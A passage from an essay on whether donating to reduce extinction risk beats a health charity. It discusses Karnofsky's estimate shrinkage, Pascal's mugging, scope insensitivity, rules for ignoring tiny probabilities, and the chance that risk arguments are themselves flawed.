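Each $1,000 spent on the survey lowered the risk by 10^-11, which saved 0.08 lives in a population of eight billion. Kaas compared this with international aid that saves a life for $1,000. The gap is narrower for the health charity, which saves a life for about $5,000, but $1,000 given to it still saves 0.2 lives, more than the survey does if only living people count. The survey does more good than the charity if humanity's future is worth more than one and a half times as much as the lives of everyone now alive. Kaas expects later surveys to achieve less for the money because the first one did the easiest work.

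Shrinkage hardly changes this figure, because astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike and can track those that remain. The survey therefore shows that some efforts to prevent extinction can have solid estimates. But it doesn't make a charity's figures more reliable when they depend on guesses about politics or future technology.

For shakier cases, Kaas uses an all-or-nothing model, in which an estimate is either exactly right or the effort achieves nothing. His example is Anna Salamon's estimate, from a talk at the Singularity Summit, that research on AI risk saves eight living people per dollar. The health charity saves one life per $5,000, so the research has the higher expected value if the estimate has more than a 1 in 40,000 chance of being right. Kaas thinks the estimate is probably too high, but not by a factor of 10,000.

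That may be too generous, because at eight lives per dollar, $100 million would lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. The model also leaves out everything between complete success and no effect. If the true figure is a hundred-thousandth of Salamon's, for example, the research does some good but less than the health charity.

### What Karnofsky was defending

In the comments on Kaas's post, Karnofsky agreed with its title. He had meant shrinkage to rule out giving only to a charity that makes no strong case for its own impact and relies on the size of the stakes, as in Pascal's mugging. Kaas agreed that a donor need not support whoever names the largest number. They still disagreed about how strong a charity's case has to be, and probably about whether MIRI's was strong enough.

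Karnofsky also said that readers had misunderstood his prior. It described how good an action is in expectation compared with other actions, so he could accept that extraordinary outcomes happen. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), he explains this with a naive investor who makes 100 investments. A few will probably make enormous gains, yet each may have been a bad bet when the investor made it. Similarly, the success of smallpox vaccination doesn't by itself show that a donor could have identified it beforehand. This answers some of Shulman's examples well, but it is a weaker response to the asteroid survey, whose expected value people could estimate in advance.

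He also denied that giving a claim a tiny probability means being closed to evidence. If someone draws a random whole number between 1 and 10^100, each number has a probability of 10^-100, yet people will believe a simple report of the result. The report is convincing because people would be unlikely to name that number if a different one had come up. A claim to save 10^30 lives is much weaker evidence, since a mistaken calculation could easily produce it.

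Karnofsky suspected that people who rely on tiny chances of vast benefits tend to forget the indirect effects of ordinary good works. A child who survives malaria may help make the world richer, which may affect the distant future. Kaas, for example, had guessed that saving a life in a poor country brings forward the settlement of space by about 25 milliseconds. For the distant future, that is worth about as much as lowering the risk of extinction by one part in billions of billions, far less than $1,000 spent on the asteroid survey achieved. But economic growth could also raise or lower the risk of extinction. Karnofsky believed that it lowers the risk on balance, and promised to defend this view later.

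### One chain of reasoning or many perspectives

GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) gives Karnofsky's broader account of what he distrusted. It contrasts two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, puts a best guess on each step and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes what each one favours, and limits the influence of any that is very uncertain, however extreme its conclusion.

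His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people settle space. A sequence thinker halves the vaccine charity's estimate for weak evidence and halves it again for doubts about the charity's competence. She discounts the space charity's estimate by 95% for speculation, 75% for competence, 80% for unfavourable expert opinion and 95% for the poor record of similar charities. That leaves a quarter of the vaccine charity's original estimate and 1/8,000 of the space charity's, so she still chooses the space charity if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. A cluster thinker, given the same facts, chooses the vaccine charity because the better-supported considerations favour it.

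*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* gives Karnofsky's formal version. In the simplest case, each perspective gets a weight of one divided by the square of its uncertainty. Suppose the woman considers three perspectives. The charity's calculation gives 50 lives, with an uncertainty of 50. The record of similar projects suggests 0.1 lives, and expert opinion suggests 0.2, each with an uncertainty of 0.5. The weighted average is about 0.152 lives, compared with 0.15 without the charity's calculation. If the charity had claimed 5,000 lives, with an uncertainty of 5,000, the average would be even closer to 0.15.

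Karnofsky's main reason for thinking this way is that one mistaken step can ruin a long argument. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument for having one's body frozen after death, which depends on ten propositions that Hanson thought were each 50% to 80% likely. If one of them is a hundred thousand times less likely than that, or if the argument leaves out an eleventh, the resulting estimate is worthless. Karnofsky adds that good forecasters usually combine several models and don't let one outlier decide the forecast. Similarly, a drunk man who has thought of an ingenious reason to jump off a roof shouldn't jump, even if he can't find the flaw in his reasoning.

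Karnofsky still thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas that other people can check. He had been slow to accept some conclusions, including several about global catastrophic risks, because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. He also admits that cluster thinking can give "this charity seems better run" as much weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important", which looks strange if both statements are true.

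The formal version also has weaknesses. It assumes that the perspectives' errors are independent. If experts dismiss a risk because nobody has studied it, and similar projects have a poor record because nobody has funded them properly, the woman is partly counting the same neglect twice. When Karnofsky later decided that no established field had the relevant expertise on AI risk, he in effect removed one of these perspectives. He also says that his conclusions hold for distributions with very fat tails, but his worked example uses medians because the means came out unrealistically high. That is awkward for a donor who maximises expected value, because such a donor cares about the mean, which a fat tail can dominate.

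In a 2014 email conversation, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed what this implies for a donor who knows little. Yudkowsky thought it wildly unreasonable to suppose that the charity that saves the most lives now is also the best for the distant future. Karnofsky said he was instead claiming that someone who understands health charities but not existential risk should give to a health charity until she has learned more. He compared her to a good dentist who knows nothing about Africa but wants to spend a week helping Africans, and who should probably spend it working as a dentist. Yudkowsky called this claim far more reasonable, though not necessarily true.

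The advice suits the woman if she has only the extinction charity's calculation to go on. Shrinkage lowers her estimate from 50 lives towards what an ordinary effort achieves, while the evidence for the health charity's 0.2 lives is much firmer. She should therefore give her $1,000 to the health charity. Karnofsky's argument gives her no reason to spend it on herself. A donor who has studied the extinction charity closely could reasonably give to that charity instead.

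### Why the sign stays open

Shrinkage changes how much good the woman should expect, but it doesn't help her much in judging whether the charity does good or harm. With Karnofsky's prior centred on 0, the final estimate, x/(1 + s²), always has the same sign as x. Since 0 stands for the average charity, a final estimate near 0 means this charity is about average, not that it does nothing.

She can get a worse-than-average result only if her prior was already below 0. If she thinks projects of this kind average −0.5, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 gives a final figure of about −0.4. That figure is negative only because her prior is, and she would need evidence for that prior, such as a record of similar efforts backfiring. The log-normal version can't represent a charity that does harm, because it has no negative values.

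One commenter on Kaas's post argued that this matters most for dangers that people create, such as AI, because funding some groups could make the danger worse. If a charity lists only the ways its work might help, a donor who adds them up learns little about whether the total effect is positive. Kaas agreed that his argument left this question open, and passed on Shulman's suggestion that a donor could use two variables. One represents the direction of the effect and is centred near zero, and the other represents its scale and is always positive, with a thick tail. If the two are independent, the expected effect is the product of their averages.

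If direction averages 0.1 and scale averages 20 lives, the gift is worth 2 lives. If shrinkage cuts the scale to 2 lives, the gift is worth 0.2 lives, the same as the health charity. Claims of harm shrink in the same way, so with an average direction of −0.1, the same cut turns a loss of 2 lives into a loss of 0.2. In 2012, Karnofsky judged that the Singularity Institute's work was more likely to raise the risk of extinction than to lower it. That was also a rough judgement about events without precedent, so by his own method a donor should mark it down.

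## Tiny chances, enormous stakes and how people feel about them

Suppose the woman has allowed for the chance that her gift backfires, lowered the charity's estimate, and still thinks her $1,000 would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Counting only people now alive, the gift saves eight lives in expectation, forty times as many as the health charity would save. She may still refuse, because a one in a billion chance seems too small to act on, however much is at stake.

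This is the hardest form of premise 4, because it assumes that giving lowers the risk on balance and that the estimate has already been adjusted. Under the basic test she should give, so to justify refusing she has to reject the test for chances this small. Critics who reject it usually start from a story in which it leads to an absurd conclusion.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are shorthand for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger again.

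The threat is almost certainly empty, but it is a problem for anyone who makes decisions by multiplying probabilities by stakes. Formal versions of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely, halve the probability of a hypothesis for every binary digit added to its description. Ten more digits reduce the probability by a factor of about a thousand. But a few extra symbols turn three victims into 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

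The name comes from Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies religious belief. Yudkowsky thought the wager easy to answer. For every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who punishes it, and since infinite rewards are all the same size, they arguably cancel. Finite payoffs need not cancel exactly, and then even a slight difference between two tiny probabilities determines what to do. He worried about an AI that followed the arithmetic where a person would dismiss the result. He had no solution, but said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

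One reader asked why paying should make the deaths less likely rather than more. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third argued that someone who gives in to such threats lets anybody control her by naming a big enough number. That is a sensible reason for a policy of refusing, but it doesn't fix the arithmetic, because the cost of being cheated for a lifetime is still trivial compared with 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths.

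In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a one in 1,000 chance that he will. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents instead, Pascal lowers his estimate, because he doubts the man has that much money.

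The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any number of happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10^16) chance that the mugger has this power and will keep any promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which makes the expected net gain 99 days. Pascal believes that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, so he hands over the wallet.

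The mugger's trick works because he gets Pascal to name a probability before telling him what the promise will be. Pascal had become more sceptical when the mugger promised more money, but he then gave a single probability for every promise, however extravagant. He could have let the probability fall as fast as the promise grew, much as Karnofsky's shrinkage does with charities' claims. Russell (2022) wrote a sequel to the dialogue, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, in which a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. Russell explores how far this would help Pascal plan to avoid future muggings.

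It is also possible to refuse the mugger without giving up expected value. Paying him is only one way five dollars might save an astronomical number of people. The money could instead help buy a mosquito net for a child who grows up to discover other universes and rescue everyone in them. That story is ridiculous, but it isn't obviously less likely than the mugger's, and he has given no reason to think that paying him is the better option. A charity that works on extinction can usually give such a reason, since trying to prevent extinction directly seems more likely to succeed than saving a random child who might later prevent it. A deeper problem remains, because an expected value calculation that includes every ridiculous story may never produce an answer.

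### Whether a long shot is a mugging

Karnofsky had said that donating to reduce the risk of extinction was worthwhile only if it did not amount to giving in to a mugging. In the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post, Nick Beckstead replied that a low chance of making the difference is normal when many people share a task. In some swing states, a single vote has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. Voters may have better uses for their time, but nobody would describe voting as giving in to a mugging.

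Beckstead considered a one-percentage-point fall in the risk of extinction more important than a good election result. In expectation, it would have saved 70 million of the people then alive. So if voting doesn't count as a mugging, neither should an effort with a one in 10 million chance of achieving that fall, which amounts to lowering the risk by one in a billion. He saw a weakness in the comparison, since millions of other people vote while few work to prevent extinction, but he wasn't sure whether it mattered.

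Beckstead couldn't prove that anyone could lower the risk by one in a billion, but he found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations would. If those donations total $40,000, each $1,000 lowers the risk by 2.5 × 10^-11, which is exactly the break-even effect if we count only people now alive. If they total $400,000, each $1,000 lowers it by only a tenth as much. A gift can therefore meet Beckstead's standard and still do less good than mosquito nets, and he acknowledged that other uses of the money might have higher expected returns.

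Karnofsky answered that he didn't object to low probabilities. He would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion early deaths if he were highly confident in the figures. He used "mugging" to mean a case in which he could tell only that the probability seemed very low, because the claim was a story without serious empirical grounding. He couldn't name a probability low enough to justify refusing, but he thought paying would be foolish.

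Beckstead replied that people can often set a minimum for a probability even when they can't give an exact figure. He didn't know how likely the copper market was to do very well in 30 years, but he was confident the chance was at least one in 1,000, and he would bet accordingly. He thought many existential risks had similar minimums, such as one in a million. Karnofsky said he couldn't comfortably put the Singularity Institute's chance of success above any threshold, even one far too small to write out in full. He added that different conclusions would follow if someone was confident the chance exceeded 0.01%.

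Beckstead's minimum probabilities are easier to defend for the dangers than for the effects of the gifts. If a pandemic has at least a one in a million chance of ending humanity, the woman can infer little from that about how $1,000 would change the chance. Still, Karnofsky's refusal to accept any minimum is hard to maintain, for a reason raised in a later argument.

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews complained that the probabilities in such calculations are made up. He suggested that a gift of $1,000 might lower the risk from AI by 10^-17 or by something like 10^-66. With 10^52 future lives at stake, the gift would save 10^35 lives in the first case and less than a trillionth of a life in the second, and he didn't believe that anyone could tell which was right. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can, because 10^-66 is not a serious estimate of anything. He described a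 scientist who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sweeps him up, a meteorite strikes him in mid-air and terrorists blow up the roof he lands on. The newspaper that falls over his body reports a tied presidential election between two unlikely candidates, and lottery numbers that match his ticket for the second week running. Alexander put the chance of all this at about 10^-65, which makes it ten times as likely as a charity's success would be at 10^-66.

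This rules out 10^-66, and Karnofsky's still smaller numbers, as a chance of success, but not as the net effect that the basic test uses. If the chances of success and backfire are each about 10^-9, the difference between them can be 10^-66, zero or negative. The story of tornadoes and lottery tickets also doesn't help a donor who counts only people now alive, because she needs to tell 10^-10 from 10^-12.

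### How far to trust a feeling

Much of the case against acting on tiny chances rests on intuition. Nearly everyone feels that paying Pascal's mugger would be absurd, but that feeling may come from experience with swindlers and have little to do with probability. Karnofsky's example of a billion deaths is a better test of intuitions about probability, because nobody is making threats and the figures are reliable. He was willing to pay in that case.

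People also respond weakly to large numbers. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Exxon expected the government to use surveys to put a price on the damage, and it commissioned research on whether such surveys work. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked each person what they would pay to prevent the deaths of either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory waterfowl.

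The researchers received 1,205 responses and analysed 855 after removing protests, outliers and answers that gave no amount. The sums that people offered did not rise with the number of birds. In a companion survey on oil spills, people likewise offered no more to limit the damage from all spills than from small ones alone. Their answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. 34% of respondents agreed to pay $1,000 when the researchers named that price, but only 3% of those who chose their own figure offered that much.

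Exxon had an interest in this result, though one of the researchers later wrote that the company put no pressure on them. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames such findings on poor surveys. People may doubt that a programme will deliver what it promises, or treat a vaguely described good as a symbol of something larger. Carson found more than 30 tests that compared separate groups, though critics had claimed there were few. Using the original graph from a famous example, he also calculated that Toronto residents would pay about 50% more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area, rather than only slightly more, as had been claimed.

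Carson points out that economic theory implies people should pay more for more of a good thing, but not how much more. That is a fair defence of the surveys, but it helps less with the woman's problem, since 50% more for a whole province's lakes is still a very small increase. The evidence is also mixed. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four different sizes in Arctic Norway, and their main analysis didn't clearly show whether size mattered.

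If people feel almost the same about 2,000 birds as about 200,000, their feelings can hardly measure the difference between eight billion lives and 10^16. The woman's sense that 10^16 lives aren't much more important than eight billion is therefore poor evidence that they aren't. But the experiment doesn't show that they are a million times as important. Someone who offers the same sum for any number of birds may simply have decided how much to spend on wildlife this year.

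Feelings about probability are unreliable too. In a study published in 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four out of five took the certain sum. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both chances by four, offering a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% preferred the chance of 4,000. This change shouldn't affect which option is better, even for someone who dislikes risk and values each extra pound less than the one before, so certainty itself seems to appeal to people.

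That appeal could make the health charity look better than it is compared with an effort to prevent extinction. But in the same study, 72% of those asked chose a one in 1,000 chance of 5,000 pounds over a certain 5 pounds. People who buy lottery tickets also like long shots, so mishandling small probabilities could make the woman too keen to give as easily as it could make her too reluctant.

### Mistake or preference

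In 2022, LessWrong users argued about whether this kind of reluctance is a mistake. Some readers wondered whether to stop working on AI risk and enjoy the time they had left, since success seemed so unlikely. One commenter replied that giving up would make sense if the stakes were 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as large as a person's remaining happiness. With a whole future at stake, the ratio is vastly greater, and the commenter thought giving up appeals to people only because they can't feel how much greater it is.

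A second commenter answered that utilitarianism, the view that everyone should maximise total welfare, has little to do with what people value. This commenter would not accept a year of torture to raise the chance of a good future by an astronomically small amount. The first commenter said they would accept the year of torture if it were certain to produce ten planets of thriving civilisations, or would at least take a pill that gave them the resolve to do so. They admitted that a tiny chance of filling the universe with such civilisations felt less tempting, which they attributed to a poor grasp of large quantities and an attachment to certainty that they didn't endorse.

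The second commenter suspected that "resolve" is often a lie people tell themselves to explain why their actions don't match their stated values. Taking the pill would count against this suspicion, but the second commenter didn't expect the first to take it. They would choose their own child over a network of civilisations they would never hear of and that would do nothing for them. A third participant said they would take the pill, but admitted such values are unusual. Someone else disagreed, pointing out that many people have died for others. Another participant would suffer the torture to save ten existing planets but not to create ten new ones, since nobody is harmed by never being born.

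The first two commenters disagreed less than they seemed to, because both would ignore some tiny chances. The first agreed that nobody should work hard to raise humanity's chance of survival from one in 10^(10^100) to five times that. They disagreed about how small a chance must be before it can be ignored, and about how much a person has to give up for strangers.

The torture example combines these two questions. A person may refuse because the chance is too small or because a year of torture is too great a sacrifice. One way to separate these reasons is to let her decide how to spend money that someone else has already donated. If she still avoids the option with a tiny chance of success, she isn't doing so to spare herself a sacrifice.

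The quantities can also be made easier to grasp. Suppose she can save one person for certain or take a one in 100 chance of saving 200. These numbers are small enough to imagine, so if she prefers to save the one person, a failure of imagination probably isn't why. Suppose instead that she refuses to pay $1,000 to lower the risk by one in 40 billion, but gladly supports a plan in which a million people like her lower it from 1% to 0.9975%. The description has probably influenced her, unless she has a reason to treat a group's choice differently from her own.

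Her considered judgement should count for more than her first reaction. If she understands the numbers, sees them described in several ways and still doesn't want to correct her reluctance, it is hard to call it a mistake. Her reluctance would then show what she values, but that preference may not be morally right, however much she has thought about it.

### What different rules recommend

A theory of choice can replace case-by-case intuitions with a rule. To compare several, suppose that the woman receives three offers and that none of them can backfire:

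- For $1,000, a charity offers a 10^-9 chance of saving the eight billion people now alive.
- For $1,000, another offers a 10^-13 chance of securing 10^16 future lives.
- For $5, a mugger offers what she judges to be a 10^-16 chance of saving 10^30 people in another universe.

The alternative in each case is the health charity, which saves 0.2 lives for $1,000 or 0.001 lives for $5. For simplicity, the table treats those gains as certain.

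| Rule | People now alive | Future lives | Mugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Give | Give | Pay |
| Limit total value to that of 100 billion lives | Give | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ignore chances below one in two quadrillion | Give | Give | Refuse |
| Ignore chances below one in 10,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Reject only stochastically dominated options, with a background spread of 10^12 lives | Give | Either is permissible | Either is permissible |

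Four of the five rules favour the gift that would save people alive today. A critic who wants to refuse it because its chance of success is tiny needs a far stricter rule than they would need to refuse the mugger.

If utility is bounded, no outcome is worth more than some ceiling, however many people it saves. In the table, saving N people is worth K × N/(K + N) lives, where the ceiling K is 100 billion. Saving 8 billion people is then worth about 7.4 billion lives, and saving 10^16 people is worth just under 100 billion.

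A ceiling on value stops the mugger from winning by naming a larger number. The drawback appears near the ceiling, where, on the same curve, saving a trillion people for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving a thousand trillion. If the ceiling applies to all the value in the world, the importance of saving a child may also depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt or live in distant galaxies.

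**Ignoring small chances.** The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero before calculating expected value. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in 1714 that people should neglect such small probabilities. The table's lower cut-off, about one in two quadrillion, is Monton's. The higher one comes from the 18th-century naturalist Buffon, who reasoned that a healthy man of 56 ignores his one in 10,000 chance of dying that day.

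Ignoring probabilities below some cut-off needs a justification. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that some probabilities violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory, though its definition is, by its own account, still a little arbitrary. An obvious candidate is the assumption that gambles average out. Tarsney describes a standard defence of expected value, which is that maximising it will almost certainly do better than any other rule over a long enough series of independent choices. But chances of one in a billion don't average out in a lifetime. Even after a thousand such gifts, the woman would have only a one in a million chance that any had succeeded.

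However, a sharp cut-off creates strange jumps in value. With 10^30 lives at stake, a chance just above Monton's threshold is worth hundreds of trillions of lives, while one just below it is worth nothing. Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 is also much too high for ordinary life, since most people fasten their seat belts even though the chance of dying on any one car journey is far lower.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain. He argues that the alternatives are worse, because anyone who rejects fanaticism must turn down attractive trade-offs and may have to let distant events that her choices don't affect influence what she chooses.

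The drawback is that she may have to pay the mugger, and that some expected value calculations give no finite answer. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. There are infinitely many possible results and each adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A person who maximises expected value should therefore prefer one round of this game to any finite good, although she has a 75% chance of winning 4 units or less.

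A paradox from Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas shows why it is hard to avoid costs like these. Suppose the woman can save one person for certain. She may swap this for a 99% chance of saving ten people, which seems a clear improvement. She may then keep swapping, each time lowering her chance by 1% of its current value and multiplying the number of people by ten. Every swap looks as good as the first. But after 2,500 swaps, she will almost certainly save nobody, because her chance of saving 10^2500 people is only about one in 80 billion.

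If she accepts every swap, she ends up with the kind of gamble that made the mugging look absurd. If she refuses one, she has to say that a slightly lower chance isn't worth taking at that point and, in the general version of the paradox, that no larger prize would make it worth taking. Her only other option is to say that each swap is an improvement but the last gamble isn't better than the first. Then "better than" doesn't carry over from one step to the next, and she could accept a series of swaps that brings her back to where she started. Since every view has a strange implication, the absurdity of paying the mugger isn't enough by itself to refute expected value.

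Tarsney looks for a more modest rule, based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. A ticket with a 20% chance of $100 dominates one with a 10% chance of $100. On its own, the rule gives the woman very little guidance. It doesn't even rank a 99% chance of saving a million people above saving one person for certain, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one.

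Tarsney adds background uncertainty. A young woman choosing a pension fund cares about her total wealth at 65, much of which doesn't depend on the fund. Similarly, someone who cares about the total value in the world is unsure how much there is already. Enough background uncertainty can make an option with a higher expected value dominate the alternative, although this happens less easily when that option's advantage rests on a smaller chance of a more extreme payoff.

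For an illustration, suppose her uncertainty about the total follows a two-sided exponential curve, which peaks in the middle and falls away at a constant rate on both sides. Call its spread b. A chance p of saving S people then dominates saving a small number s for certain when, to a close approximation,

p × b × (1 − e^(−S/b)) ≥ s

When the stakes S are much smaller than b, the spread of the background, the left side is nearly p × S, the ordinary expected value. When S is much larger than b, the left side can't exceed p × b, so b effectively caps the stakes. With b at 10^12 lives, the rule requires only the gift for people now alive.

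The answer depends on the shape of the curve as well as its width. With an ordinary bell curve, whose tails are thinner, a long shot never dominates a certain gain. It may also seem odd that the woman's obligations depend on her uncertainty about distant places that her gift can't affect. Tarsney accepts that this looks implausible at first, but defends it.

### When small chances add up

Anyone who ignores small chances has to decide whether to assess gifts separately or together. Suppose a thousand donors each consider giving $1,000 to a charity that works to prevent extinction. Each gift would lower the risk of extinction by 10^-9, so together they would lower it by 10^-6. If all the donors ignore chances below one in ten million, each treats her own gift as worthless and gives to the health charity instead. Their million dollars saves 200 lives. A foundation following the same rule with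 the same million dollars would count the 10^-6 reduction and fund the extinction charity, saving an expected 8,000 people now alive.

The rule has the same problem when applied to actions that increase risk. If a thousand laboratories each run an experiment that raises the risk of extinction by 10^-9, the rule allows every one of them to ignore the danger, even though each experiment causes eight deaths in expectation and together they cause 8,000.

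The obvious repair, applying the cut-off to the whole project, depends on what counts as the project. The woman's gift is part of the charity's budget for this year, of everything it will ever do and of humanity's entire effort against extinction, and some of these may pass the cut-off while others fail. The result also depends on how she groups her own gifts. If she treats each monthly payment as a separate choice, she may ignore all of them, while a plan to give for the rest of her life might pass.

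Grouping helps to separate her case from the mugger's. A million gifts to a competent charity can pay for a million times as much work, so their effects add up, at least until the best opportunities run out. A million payments to muggers from the Seventh Dimension are hardly more likely to work than one, because they all fail if the Seventh Dimension doesn't exist. The woman can therefore ask why her chance is so small. If it is small because she is paying for a thousandth of a project with a fair chance of success, her position resembles the voter's. If the charity's approach depends on one very unlikely theory, more money won't help much, and she has more reason to look for a way of protecting people that is more likely to work, as Yudkowsky later advised.

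### The wish to make a difference oneself

Some donors accept this arithmetic and still choose the health charity because they want their own gift to achieve something. Effective altruists have discussed the case of Alex, an imaginary donor who will give away $1 million over a lifetime. Alex can save 250 people by funding health programmes at $4,000 a life. Funding work on existential risk would save 2,500 people in expectation but would probably make no difference. Alex chooses the health programmes, and the question is whether this is selfish.

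Alex's worry that a gift might be useless differs from ordinary caution about outcomes. Suppose a valley has an even chance of flooding next year. A gift towards a flood barrier saves ten people if the flood comes and nobody if it doesn't, while the same gift to a clinic saves four people either way. The barrier saves more people in expectation, and it also saves more if the valley floods, which is the worse case. Someone who is cautious about what happens to the valley should therefore fund the barrier. Only a donor who minds that her own gift might be useless has a reason to prefer the clinic.

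Alex isn't selfish in the usual sense, since people who keep $1 million for themselves do far less for others. Yet if Alex really believes the estimates, the choice gives up 2,250 lives in expectation for the sake of Alex's own role in saving lives, and the people who would have lived don't care who saved them. If Alex would be glad to see another donor spend the same sum on reducing existential risk, then Alex already thinks that work is the better use of money and objects only to being the one whose money may achieve nothing.

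Alex could have better reasons for the same choice. The estimate of 2,500 lives may be much shakier than the estimate of 250, in which case Alex should lower it before comparing the two. Donors who can see some results may also keep giving longer. One researcher who had moved from work on tropical diseases to work on existential risk described a nagging worry that he would never know whether his work had mattered. He could accept it if the danger he worked on never arrived, or if someone else played the decisive part. He eased the worry by donating to a charity that treats disease, and he thought it healthy for a community to contain both kinds of donor.

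The health charity may not offer the woman the satisfaction she wants from such a small gift. Suppose it orders nets in shipments that cost $1 million and save 200 lives. Her $1,000 then has about a one in 1,000 chance of paying for an extra shipment, and otherwise it changes nothing. The gift still saves 0.2 lives in expectation, but if she can't bear a 99.9% chance of making no difference, she shouldn't give to the health charity either.

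## The reply that better designs may exist and low estimates may be wrong

Suppose the woman estimates that giving $1,000 to the charity would lower the risk of extinction by 10^-13, which is about what Jones's main case implies. That is 250 times less than the break-even effect of 2.5 × 10^-11, so she chooses the health charity. Someone could reply that her estimate may be badly wrong, or accept it and argue that other ways of reducing the risk, including untried ones, may work much better.

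People tend to make these two points together, but the points support different uses of the money. If her low estimate is wrong, this charity may deserve the $1,000. If better designs exist, she has a reason to fund them or a search for them, but this charity may still deserve nothing.

### The chance that an argument is wrong

Suppose a careful scientific report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that it would be naive to adopt this figure. It is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and an argument that looks sound may contain a mistake. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

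P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose a reader thinks the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that there is a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The last term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one in a billion accident.

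Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations, and give examples of errors in each. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his time didn't include radioactive heat. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. If each of the three parts is 99% likely to be right, the whole argument has about a 3% chance of being flawed.

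That assumption isn't especially pessimistic. One statistical estimate they cite implies that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Another study checked a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly rounding and copying errors.

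Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth, for instance by creating a black hole. One argument for its safety is that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions, many at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or stars. An earlier analysis of this kind, for an American collider, put the risk from one type of accident below 2 × 10^-9 a year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the 2 × 10^-9 bound.

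The American safety case did have a flaw. Nobody can observe a planet on which everyone has died, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider began running. After correcting for it, they put the risk from accelerators below 10^-12 a year, so the flaw doesn't seem to have hidden a larger danger. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which is a reason to keep P(X|not A) low.

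For the Geneva collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate up to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of a disaster that kills everyone would then have to be below 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and wanted more analysis before anyone relied on the safety report. They stressed that their numbers were illustrative.

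### From a catastrophe to a gift

The same formula works for the efficacy of a gift, since averages combine in the same way as probabilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the woman's reasoning is wrong and that in this case $1,000 lowers the risk by 10^-8. The average effect is then

0.99 × 10^-13 + 0.01 × 10^-8 ≈ 10^-10

This is four times the break-even effect and saves an expected 0.8 people now alive, compared with 0.2 for the health charity. Nearly all of the total comes from the possibility that she is wrong, and only a thousandth comes from her own estimate.

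The result depends heavily on the figure of 10^-8, which is generous. At that rate, a billion dollars would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, ten times the most optimistic estimate from Lifland's figures. If the hidden effect is 10^-9, the average falls to about 10^-11 and the health charity is again the better choice, unless the chance of error is at least 2.5%.

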